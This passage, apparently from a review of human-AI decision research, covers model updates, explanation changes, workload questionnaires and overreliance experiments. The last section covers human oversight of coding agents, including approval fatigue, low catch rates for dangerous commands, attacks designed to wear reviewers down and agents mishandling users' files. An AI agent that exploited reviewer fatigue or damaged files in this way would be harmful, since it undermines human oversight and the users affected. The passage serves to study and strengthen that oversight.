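The remedy that Bansal and colleagues propose is to penalise new errors during training. A classifier usually learns by minimising a loss, which is large when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. They add a second term:

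total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (ordinary loss on cases the old version got right)

The developer chooses λ. If it is 1, cases that the old version got right count double. For example, if the new version gives the correct answer a probability of 40%, the loss is normally 0.92, but 1.83 if the old version got that case right. Bansal and colleagues also tried training the new version to imitate the old one's predictions, but simple imitation encourages it to copy the old one's mistakes.

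Raising λ at first improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but further increases reduced accuracy more. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019), a summary of the same research, recommends explaining the changes to users when more compatibility would reduce accuracy too much.

A less accurate version may be the better choice. Suppose the penalty produces a version that is right on 975 of the doctor's 1,000 patients. Of its 25 errors, 20 are on younger patients and 5 on elderly ones. She catches the 20 and accepts the 5, so she makes 5 wrong decisions instead of the 20 she would make with the 98% version. Her colleague who accepts every answer would make 25 instead of 20.

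People rely on a model in different ways, so Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) adapted the penalty to individual users in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*. This improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by about 20% on average and by up to 300% for some users.

### When only the explanations change

An update can also change a model's reasons without changing its answers. *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) used three experiments, again on Mechanical Turk, to test how this affects trust. For each of 30 cases, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and the two features that contributed most to it, and then gave a final answer. They never learned which answers were right.

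After 15 cases, participants rated the model and were told that it was being updated. Each then used one of three new versions, which all gave the same answers on the remaining cases. One version gave the same reasons the old version would have given, one gave about half the same reasons, and one gave almost entirely different reasons.

In the first experiment, 361 people judged whether mushrooms were poisonous. Most people know little about gill spacing or stalk shape, so they could notice new reasons but could hardly judge them. The other two experiments were about loan defaults. In a pilot study, 184 people had rated income, credit score and loan amount the most relevant features, and the applicant's state and two calendar months the least relevant. In one loan experiment, with 394 people, the old version gave irrelevant reasons and the dissimilar updates replaced them with relevant ones.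 In the other, with 412 people, the dissimilar updates replaced relevant reasons with irrelevant ones.

The table compares people whose explanations changed almost entirely with people whose explanations stayed the same. The effects are in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Experiment | Change noticed | Agreement with the AI | Stated trust | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
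| Mushrooms | +0.20 (−0.03 to 0.43) | No reliable effect | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |
| Loans, reasons became relevant | +0.42 (0.17 to 0.69) | No reliable effect | +0.27 (−0.004 to 0.53) | +0.38 (0.12 to 0.63) |
| Loans, reasons became irrelevant | No reliable effect | No reliable effect | −0.20 (−0.41 to 0.02) | −0.39 (−0.60 to −0.17) |

People could notice the changes, but more easily in some experiments than in others. In the mushroom experiment, the result was clearer for the group whose reasons changed by about half (+0.23, interval 0.02 to 0.46). In the last experiment, only people who had correctly answered all three questions about how the old version worked reliably noticed a change.

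In the loan experiments, trust and satisfaction rose when the new reasons fitted what people already believed and fell when they did not. The effects on trust are less certain than those on satisfaction because the intervals for trust just include zero. Among people who had answered all three questions correctly, both effects were larger and none of the intervals included zero. Their trust rose by 0.52 standard deviations when the reasons fitted their beliefs and fell by 0.52 when they did not, while their satisfaction rose by 0.69 and fell by 0.61.

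Within each experiment, the new versions were equally accurate on the cases people saw, so observed accuracy does not explain these differences in trust. The differences could still be reasonable, since a model that judges borrowers by the month they opened their first credit account may well fail on the next case. But a team that surveys its users after an update could easily mistake a reaction to the explanations for a reaction to accuracy.

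The effect on agreement might differ in practice. Wang and Yin made the changes in explanation unusually obvious, so they expect subtler changes to affect agreement even less. But real updates often change answers and explanations together, and people might pay more attention to a strange explanation if it came with a surprising answer.

### Why a bigger change can look like a better model

Wang and Yin used path analysis, a set of linked regressions, to estimate which beliefs connected the new explanations to trust. They included only people who correctly answered all three questions about the old version, which left 98 people in the mushroom experiment and 112 and 120 in the two loan experiments.

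For mushrooms, the estimated chain was as follows:

1. People whose explanations changed almost entirely noticed a larger change.
2. People who noticed a larger change were more likely to think the model had become more accurate.
3. People who thought it had become more accurate agreed with it more, trusted it more and were more satisfied.

The chain had no detectable overall effect on trust. Wang and Yin suspect that the change also reduced trust in some way they did not measure.

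In the loan experiments, people who noticed a larger change again tended to think the model had become more accurate. But the change also affected how well they thought the explanations fitted their prior knowledge. This fit was more strongly linked to trust and satisfaction than perceived accuracy was, and only fit was linked to agreement. A worse fit lowered perceived accuracy, but a better fit did not reliably raise it, perhaps because people expected an update to make the model more sensible.

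Wang and Yin randomly assigned only the explanations, so the later links in each chain are correlations. A participant who generally liked the new version might have rated its accuracy, trustworthiness and fit highly for that reason.

The link between noticing a change and perceiving an improvement is still worrying, because people had no evidence that accuracy had improved. Wang and Yin suggest that people assume that updates make products better and that bigger changes mean bigger improvements. In Smith-Renner and colleagues' email experiment, many participants also expected a model to improve even though they had given it no feedback.

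### Showing people what has changed

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested whether examples could help people recognise a harmful update. The study used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy (a way of choosing its actions) from rewards. 280 people watched a program collect coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava, and corrected its moves. After each of five rounds, the system proposed the ready-made policy that best matched the corrections so far.

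One group heard only that the program had been updated. The other three watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. They saw the board they had just corrected, a random board, or the board on which the two policies' scores differed most. The researchers told participants that an update could make the program worse.

When an update made the program worse on average across 18 boards, people who saw the board with the biggest difference rejected it 72.7% of the time. Those who saw the board they had corrected rejected it only 42.0% of the time, though they were better at judging whether the program had improved on that board, the only one they had seen. The statistical tests appear to treat each person's several choices as independent, but a gap of about 30 percentage points is hard to dismiss.

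This difference did not show up in the satisfaction ratings. People who saw the same board rated the explanations 4.98 out of 7, and those who saw the board with the biggest difference rated them 4.90. The same-board group also felt they could see more clearly how their feedback had changed the program.

For a mail filter, the equivalent would be to show users emails that the old and new versions sort differently. But the most dramatic example may be unrepresentative. If an update made the program slightly better on 17 boards and much worse on one, that one board would be the example. Choosing the example also required knowing how both policies scored on every board. With that information, the researchers could have told people the average scores instead, but they did not test this.

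### The burden of keeping up

Explaining an update may also give people too much to think about. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls the underlying problem update opacity, meaning that experts cannot tell why a new version gives a different answer from the old one to the same input. A doctor might enter the same symptoms for two patients, one before an update and one after, and get different diagnoses. She already had to weigh the AI's judgement against her own, and now she must also decide which version to believe. Hatherley warns that she may defer to the newest version out of exhaustion, or because she assumes that newer is better.

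An ordinary explanation cannot resolve this because it covers only the current version. Hatherley considers explanations that compare the two versions, and "update cards" that list changes in accuracy, training data and known weaknesses. Comparisons may describe the changes only approximately, and cards may be too general to help with a particular patient. Both also give the doctor more to read and remember. Hatherley argues philosophically and does not measure this burden, which is a reason to test update notices before relying on them.

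One objection is that human experts and medical guidelines change their advice too. Hatherley replies that experts can answer questions about why they changed their minds, and that small changes to an AI can greatly alter its answers across a huge number of decisions. The reply is less convincing for guidelines, which cannot answer questions either. Hatherley acknowledges that frequent, unexplained changes to advice on protective equipment early in the COVID-19 pandemic left doctors confused and distrustful.

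Never updating the model would avoid this burden but could be worse, because an old model can become less accurate as patients, diseases and record-keeping software change. A doctor's knowledge of where it fails can then go out of date even though the model itself has not changed. Combining several small updates into one would give her fewer changes to learn, but it would leave known errors in place for longer.

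Separate updates at different sites cause a similar problem. A doctor who works at two hospitals may get different diagnoses for the same symptoms from what looks like the same system. Co-workers who compare answers could have the same problem with the personalised versions that Martinez and colleagues propose.

### What surveys show as models improve

Yearly surveys offer some evidence of how trust changes across real generations of models. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys tens of thousands of developers. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reports that the share who trusted the accuracy of AI tools fell from 43% in 2024 to the 33% mentioned in the opening section. Distrust rose by 15 percentage points, according to Tech Brew (2025). Meanwhile, Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) shows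 that use of the tools grew from 62% to 79%.

The survey didn't measure how reliable AI coding tools were on each developer's work, so it can't show whether the drop in trust was warranted. The tools improved considerably over that year, but if developers trusted them too much in 2024, the drop could still have brought their trust closer to the tools' actual reliability.

Trust could also fall because people start using better tools for harder work. Suppose a tool writes short functions correctly 85% of the time and whole features 40% of the time, so a developer uses it only for short functions. A new version raises these figures to 90% and 60%, and she starts using it equally often for both. The tool is better at each task, but the accuracy she experiences falls from 85% to 75%, so lower trust would accurately reflect her experience.

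The mix of users changes too, so the share who trust AI can fall even if nobody changes their mind. For example, 620 of every 1,000 developers might use AI, and half of them might trust it. If another 170 start using it the next year and only 20% of these newcomers trust it, trust among users falls from 50% to about 44%.

Even the basic figures are hard to compare. ADTmag reports a second trust figure from the 2025 survey, 29%, down from 40%. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that respondents choose to take part and that frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey. In 2026, Stack Overflow also changed its question about AI use and stopped asking respondents whether they were developers by profession. That year's survey received 30,903 responses, compared with about 49,000 the year before (Stack Overflow,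 2026).

News reports can also use "distrust" to mean something other than doubt about a tool's accuracy. The headline of *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* (Cawley, 2026) refers to distrust in how AI may affect developers' jobs. A developer could worry about her job precisely because she thinks the tools are accurate.

To measure calibration, researchers would have to survey the same developers each year about how many of 100 specified tasks the current tools would complete correctly, and then run the tools on those tasks. They could use the results to calculate the slope described earlier.

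### Steps for a release

The evidence suggests the following order for a release, although none of these studies tested the whole sequence:

1. **Compare both versions on the same recent cases.** If there are only two possible answers, exactly one version is right whenever they disagree, so the team can find every new error by checking the disagreements. In the example of 1,000 patients, there would be at most 70. Finding no new errors in 1,000 cases would still leave room for a true rate of up to about 0.3%.
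2. **Find out where the new errors fall.** The team should group them by features that users can see, such as a patient's age or an email's sender, and compare them with the cases that users usually accept without checking.
3. **Fix the errors users are least likely to catch.** The team can retrain the new version with a penalty for new errors, or let the old version keep handling the affected cases. A company that buys its model from someone else may only have the second option.
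4. **Check the confidence scores again.** Users may have learned to discount an overconfident model. If the new version's scores are accurate, the same habit will make them trust it too little.
5. **Test the update on experienced users.** New recruits have no old habits to unlearn, so they would miss the main problem. The team should switch half of a group of experienced users to the new version and compare how many wrong answers each half accepts.
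6. **Tell users what to do differently.** A notice for a mail filter could read: "This version makes fewer mistakes overall, but more on emails from banks. Please check those." It could include a few emails that the two versions sort differently, both typical cases and serious new errors.
7. **Release the update gradually.** The team should start with a small share of users, keep the old version available, and check a random sample of accepted answers during the first weeks. Any running score that users see should start again from zero, because the old version earned the previous one.

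## Measuring and limiting workload without chasing satisfaction

Reading an update notice, checking an explanation and correcting a label all take effort, and people who get tired of it may stop checking. To limit that effort without losing its benefits, developers have to measure workload separately from satisfaction and find out which parts of the work help people catch errors.

### The NASA Task Load Index

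The usual workload questionnaire comes from aviation. NASA developed it in the 1980s over three years and more than 40 experiments. A person rates a task on six scales, each from 0 to 100.

Suppose a worker sorts 100 emails using the mail filter's verdicts alone, then another 100 with an explanation beside each verdict. These are her invented ratings:

| Scale | What she rates | Verdicts alone | With explanations | Weight |
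|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, looking and remembering the task took | 50 | 70 | 5 |
| Physical demand | How much bodily activity it took | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure she felt | 40 | 40 | 2 |
| Performance | How well she did and how satisfied she was with that (0 is good, 100 is poor) | 50 | 30 | 1 |
| Effort | How hard she had to work to do that well | 45 | 60 | 4 |
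| Frustration | How irritated, stressed or discouraged she felt | 65 | 50 | 3 |

The weights come from a second step. The worker sees every possible pair of scales, 15 in all, and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to her workload. A scale's weight is the number of times she picked it. There are then two ways to calculate an overall score:

raw score = sum of the six ratings / 6

weighted score = sum of (rating × weight) / 15

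With explanations, the raw score is 260 / 6, or 43.3, and the weighted score is 850 / 15, or 56.7. The next table also includes the scores a researcher would get by keeping only two of the six scales.

| Score | Verdicts alone | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| Weighted | 50.3 | 56.7 |
| Mental demand and effort only | 47.5 | 65 |
| Performance and frustration only | 57.5 | 40 |

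The same ratings can therefore show that explanations left workload unchanged, raised it or lowered it. The worker thought harder but was less frustrated and felt she did better. A study that keeps only two items, as the 2020 explainable active learning experiment did, cannot detect this trade-off.

Most researchers now skip the NASA-TLX weights, according to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), because collecting them takes time and the benefit is unclear. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, reviewed 550 studies, 29 of which compared the raw and weighted scores. The raw score was more sensitive to differences between tasks in some studies, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) notes that the two scores can differ greatly in particular cases. Asking all six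 questions and reporting each answer is a reasonable compromise. Hart says that the separate ratings help designers find the source of a problem, and that anyone who drops or rewrites scales has to validate the result as a new questionnaire.

It is also unclear whether the six scales measure a single thing. An expert review in HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025) found that the original paper did not report how consistently the items agreed. Helton, Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *The National Aviation and Space Agency Task Load Index (NASA-TLX)*, cite statistical evidence against combining the scales into one score. They replaced the performance and frustration scales with two that describe demands more directly. Both original scales overlap with satisfaction, because the performance scale includes how satisfied people were with their own performance and the frustration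 scale runs from "content" to "annoyed". If a study finds that satisfaction falls as the total score rises, part of that link may come from the wording.

The index also has no agreed level at which workload becomes too high. Ratings depend on what people did just before and on the range of tasks they have seen, so a score of 57 means little by itself. The index is more useful for comparing two displays that the same people tried in a balanced order.

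### Other signs of workload

Questionnaires depend on people's memory and their willingness to admit that they struggled. Response time avoids both problems, and software can easily record it for every case. But a user who accepts a verdict after two seconds may have found it easy to check or may not have checked it, and a user who takes a minute may have been thinking or may have been interrupted.

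A secondary task measures spare attention. For example, the worker might sort her emails and press a key whenever she hears a tone. If she reacts more slowly with one display than with the other, that display probably takes up more of her attention. The tones also add work, so this method suits a laboratory better than an office.

Physiological measures record signals from the heart, muscles, skin or brain. They can track workload from minute to minute without interrupting the person, but stress and movement also affect them. Hart found physiological measures in about 6% of the studies she reviewed.

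None of these measures shows how well people did. Hart notes that high workload doesn't always mean poor performance, since someone may do a hard task well but under unacceptable strain. Watching for rare events, which is much of the work of supervising a reliable AI, can also be exhausting, even though the person appears to be doing very little.

### What satisfaction scales leave out

The best-known questionnaire about satisfaction with software is the System Usability Scale, which John Brooke developed in 1986. People rate ten statements from 1 to 5. Five are favourable, such as "I thought the system was easy to use", and five are unfavourable. Each favourable statement scores its rating minus 1, each unfavourable statement scores 5 minus its rating, and the total times 2.5 gives a score from 0 to 100. Someone who answers 4 to every favourable statement and 2 to every unfavourable one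 scores 75.

None of the ten statements is about whether the user decided correctly or could tell when the system was wrong. One is about how confident she felt, but a user who unknowingly accepts every wrong verdict may still feel very confident.

Questions about the explanation itself have a similar weakness, because people judge their own understanding poorly. *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) cites research by Chromik and colleagues suggesting that users overestimate how well they understand explanations of single cases. It also cites Xuan and colleagues, who found that explanations people considered easy to understand were both clearer and more misleading.

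Satisfaction still matters because people can abandon a tool they dislike or switch off its warnings, but satisfaction cannot show whether the tool helps them decide.

### When checking is worth the effort

According to one account, people check advice when they expect to gain more from checking than it costs them in effort. The gain depends on four things besides the effort: the chance p that the advice is wrong, the chance q that a check will catch an error, the chance f that a check will make the person reject right advice, and the loss L from a wrong decision. If c is the cost of a check, then

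value of a check = p × q × L − (1 − p) × f × L − c

Suppose the mail filter is wrong about 20% of emails, a check catches 75% of its errors, and it leads the user to reject 5% of right verdicts. A wrong decision costs her 120 seconds and a check takes 10. The value of a check is 18 − 4.8 − 10, or about 3 seconds per email. Changing one figure at a time shows what an explanation can do:

| Situation | Figure that changes | Value of a check |
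|---|---|---|
| No explanation | None | +3.2 seconds |
| Short explanation that speeds up the check | A check takes 4 seconds | +9.2 seconds |
| Long explanation | A check takes 14 seconds | −0.8 seconds |
| Explanation that makes errors look reasonable | A check catches 50% of errors | −2.8 seconds |
| Email on which the filter is very reliable | The filter is wrong 5% of the time | −11.2 seconds |

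In the last case, checking would do harm even if it took no time, because the user would reject more correct verdicts than wrong ones.

Trust matters here because people can act only on their own estimate of p, the rate at which the advice is wrong. A user who thinks the filter is wrong 10% of the time will expect a check to lose her about 6 seconds on average, so she will not check, even though checking would actually save her 3. Even a worker who judges the filter accurately will check too little from her employer's point of view if a wrong decision loses her 2 minutes but loses her employer 20.

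### Five studies with mazes

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) used this account to explain why explanations had so often failed to reduce over-reliance. They argue that in many experiments, using the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, someone answering questions about a text can read either the text or the AI's argument about it.

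They tested the idea with mazes, where they could vary the two kinds of effort separately. Participants decided which of four exits a path led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people had achieved alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so people could find the error by following the line. The easy mazes were 10 squares wide, the medium ones 25 and the hard ones 50.

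| Study | New participants | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Size of the maze, with or without a highlighted path | The path reduced over-reliance only in the hard mazes |
| 2 | 170 | Path highlighted, or written out as "left, up, right" | Less over-reliance with the highlighted path in medium and hard mazes |
| 3 | 31 | How obvious the AI's errors were | No over-reliance when the path turned blue after crossing a wall |
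| 4 | 114 | Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer | Less over-reliance with the larger bonus |
| 5 | 76 | How much pay people would give up to get the explanation | More in medium mazes than in easy ones, and more for highlighted paths than for written ones |

The studies had 731 participants in all, because the second and third also reused data from earlier studies. The written directions contained the same information as the highlighted path, but people given the directions relied on wrong answers about as much as people given no explanation. This fits the account, because following dozens of written steps through a maze is hardly easier than solving the maze yourself.

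The fifth study measured how many credits people would give up to save effort. People repeatedly chose between a maze with only the AI's answer, for 100 credits, and a maze that also came with an explanation, for fewer credits. They gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for written directions. In the medium mazes, that difference was worth about 2 cents.

There is good evidence that effort and reward affect over-reliance, but it is less clear how far the results apply elsewhere. A highlighted path is close to a proof, because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. The income charts in Zhang and colleagues' experiments were also quick to read, but they gave people nothing to check, so the saving in effort could not have helped. To reduce over-reliance, an explanation has to take less effort to check than the task takes to do.

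The third study's result of zero over-reliance needs even more caution because it came from 15 people, each of whom saw three wrong answers. With no failures in 45 decisions, the true rate could be as high as 6% or 7%. The program also had to detect that its path had crossed a wall in order to turn it blue, and a real AI that could detect this could have looked for another path. The design is still useful where software can detect a fault but not repair it. For example, a legal research tool could mark a cited case that does not appear in any court database.

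### Thinking before seeing the advice

Another way to get people to check an AI's advice is to make it harder to accept without checking. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three designs meant to make people think before using an AI's advice. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. The AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In one design, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the AI's answer, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. The comparison group saw the advice and its explanation immediately, in some cases with a note when the AI was uncertain.

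The analysis covered 199 people. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people in the comparison group followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people using the thinking-first designs. In those cases, the comparison group found the right ingredient 8% of the time and people using the thinking-first designs found it 27% of the time, but people with no AI found it 49% of the time. The thinking-first designs therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice.

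Accuracy over all meals hardly changed, at 56% for immediate advice and 57% for the thinking-first designs. Since people did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done worse when it was right. The averages imply that accuracy in those cases fell from about 72% to 67%. In signal detection terms, part of the effect was a general shift away from the AI's advice.

The averages in this experiment only weakly support its reputation for showing that people dislike the designs that help them most. On five-point scales, average trust was 3.91 with immediate advice and 3.72 with the thinking-first designs, and average willingness to use the system often was 3.78 and 3.62. Neither difference was statistically significant, though people found the thinking-first designs more complex.

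The dislike was clear only among people high in need for cognition. Their trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 and their willingness to use the system from 3.75 to 3.44. Their over-reliance also fell the most, from 77% to 57%. Among people low in need for cognition, trust stayed at 3.93, and the fall in over-reliance from 50% to 37% was not significant. Perhaps people who enjoy thinking resented having no choice about when the design made them do it.

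Perceived difficulty was almost identical for the two kinds of design, at 2.86 and 2.84. But the measure was a single question about whether the task was difficult, and a 30-second wait can be tedious without making the task harder.

### How explanations change the load

Few experiments on AI advice have measured workload. Cau and Spano measured it by having 288 people judge eight loan applications each and rate the difficulty of each application from 1 to 7 after judging it. Depending on their group, people had no AI, an AI without explanations, or an AI with one of four kinds of explanation: similar past applications, a chart of the features that counted most, an if-then rule, or counterfactuals. A counterfactual shows a change to the application that would have reversed the AI's verdict, such as a higher income.

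The AI's confidence had the clearest effect. When it was high, people found applications about 0.4 points easier and agreed with the AI more often. But the AI was right on only two of the four high-confidence loans, compared with three of the four low-confidence ones, so the feeling of ease did not reflect its reliability. A developer who saw only the workload ratings might have concluded that confident verdicts were helping people most.

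When the AI was right, counterfactuals reduced perceived difficulty and people followed its verdicts more often. Participants still rated counterfactuals harder to understand than the feature charts. Cau and Spano found these effects in follow-up analyses rather than planned tests, so another study should confirm them. No kind of explanation improved accuracy by the strict standard they had set.

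People high and low in need for cognition did not differ in accuracy or perceived difficulty. Vasconcelos and colleagues also found no sign that the trait changed the effect of explanations in the hard mazes. Given these findings and the mixed results of the other experiments, need for cognition is a poor basis for deciding which display each user should get.

### Whether the three outcomes move together

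The table covers the experiments described so far that measured at least two of trust, satisfaction and workload. A dash marks an outcome with no comparable measurement.

| Experiment and comparison | Trust | Satisfaction | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghai and colleagues: explanations or labels only, early-stage model | Lower | Lower | Higher |
| Ghai and colleagues: explanations or labels only, late-stage model | Same | Lower | Higher |
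| Smith-Renner and colleagues: explaining a weak model | Lower | — | More frustration |
| Smith-Renner and colleagues: letting users correct a weak model | Higher | — | Less frustration |
| Buçinca and colleagues: AI advice or none | — | Higher | Lower |
| Buçinca and colleagues: thinking first, everyone | No clear change | No clear change | Same |
| Buçinca and colleagues: thinking first, high need for cognition | Lower | Lower | No clear change |
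| Newen and colleagues: uncertainty display or accuracy figures | No clear change | No clear change | — |
| Wang and Yin: update with more sensible reasons | Probably higher | Higher | — |
| Wang and Yin: update with less sensible reasons | Probably lower | Lower | — |

When trust and satisfaction both changed, they changed in the same direction. But satisfaction can fall while trust stays the same, as it did with the late-stage model in the 2020 experiment. Workload and satisfaction changed in opposite directions when both changed, although people high in need for cognition became less satisfied without a clear increase in workload.

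These are weak patterns from five experiments that measured the outcomes with different questions. Buçinca and colleagues measured satisfaction by asking whether people would like to use the system frequently, nearly the same wording as the first statement of the System Usability Scale. None of the three outcomes reliably indicated better decisions. In the meal experiment, people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong, while those who found the task harder were better at spotting the problem ingredient.

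### Useful and wasted effort

Effort is useful only if it improves people's decisions, which a workload score does not measure. Following written directions through a maze was wasted effort for most people, because it did not make them less likely to accept a wrong exit. Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's choice of ingredient was useful when the AI was wrong, but partly wasted when the AI was right.

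A team can judge whether a display is worth the extra effort by comparing the time it adds with the time saved by the errors it prevents. Suppose the filter makes 20 errors per 100 emails, and preventing an error saves 120 seconds. Asking for the user's own verdict first adds 10 seconds to each email and prevents a quarter of the errors. Over 100 emails, this adds 1,000 seconds and saves only 600 (5 × 120). Now suppose the filter has low confidence in 25 of the emails, which include 12 of its errors. Asking for a first verdict on those alone adds 250 seconds and saves 360 (3 × 120). This net gain of 110 seconds would disappear if the request also made the user reject one more of the filter's correct verdicts.

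Buçinca and colleagues recommend this kind of selective use, which requires accurate confidence scores.

### Fatigue among people who supervise AI agents

The balance between useful and wasted effort matters more now that people supervise AI agents for hours at a time. The consulting firm BCG surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers about mental fatigue from AI, which it calls "brain fry". According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of those who used AI had experienced it, and people using several tools or agents were most at risk. Fortune (2026) reports that workers whose jobs required them to oversee AI more put in 14% more mental effort and had 12% more fatigue and 19% more information overload. ITPro adds that using AI to automate routine tasks reduced burnout but did not necessarily reduce mental fatigue.

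The survey cannot show that oversight caused the fatigue, because people who oversee several agents may have more demanding jobs. The question also named AI as the cause of the fatigue, so respondents had to judge where it came from.

Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity consider this approval fatigue a core vulnerability. It also cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down.

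Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone does not show carelessness, because most requests are probably safe. But in a test of dangerous commands, people caught only 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), according to Hyrax, a website that summarised Anthropic's results. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic screening program blocked 89% of the same commands.

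Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, but people who get through more than 50 requests may also be hastier than others, and anyone who has just approved 50 safe commands has some reason to expect the next to be safe. An independent test would also be valuable because Anthropic used the results to justify making automatic screening the default.

The cost-benefit account suggests that many approval requests are not worth reading. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, reading a request takes 10 seconds, and a careful reader catches half of the dangerous commands. Even if she never rejects a safe command, reading saves time only if a dangerous one would take more than 10 / (0.001 × 0.5) = 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours, to recover from. Recovering from a deleted customer database would take far longer than that, but fixing a badly named file would not. If the requests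 for these two commands look alike, users will learn to skip both.

Some users turn off approval requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they cannot show how risky automatic approval is in general.

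Interviews suggest that people make this trade-off partly on purpose. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. But some also described checking less without noticing it at the time. A checking rule that seemed sensible at first may become a habit after many requests.

### Reducing the load

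A team choosing between displays should first decide how many of the AI's errors users need to catch, and rule out any display that falls short. It can then choose the remaining display with the lowest workload. Satisfaction helps predict whether people will keep the display switched on.

The easiest way to reduce workload is to shorten explanations while keeping the part that users can check. For a suspicious email, that part might be the sender's address with the misspelling highlighted. A paragraph about the address would take longer to read and might hide the detail that matters, much as the written directions did in the mazes.

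Showing detail on request suits users who differ in how much they want to know. In the meal experiment, hiding the advice behind a button did not work significantly better or worse than the other two thinking-first designs. But people who trust a system too much have the least reason to click. Known limits and warnings about serious errors should therefore stay visible, while the full list of features can go behind the button.

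Explanations and approval requests should appear mainly where errors are likely or would do serious harm. An agent could show its plan before it starts, then interrupt only for actions the user cannot undo. Hyrax reports that users rejected 39% of an agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Some may have rejected plans because they had changed their minds about what they wanted, but users were evidently not approving plans out of habit.

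If people miss more errors as a session goes on, giving them fewer cases per session should help. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating people between tasks, scheduling oversight for when they are alert, and planting known errors in the agent's work to see whether people catch them. A team could also use planted errors to set session length, by comparing catch rates early and late in a session and shortening sessions if the late rate is clearly lower. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 17% to 5%, the team would need about 100 planted errors at each point, so it would have to pool results across people or weeks. If someone approves a planted error, the software must block it before it takes effect.
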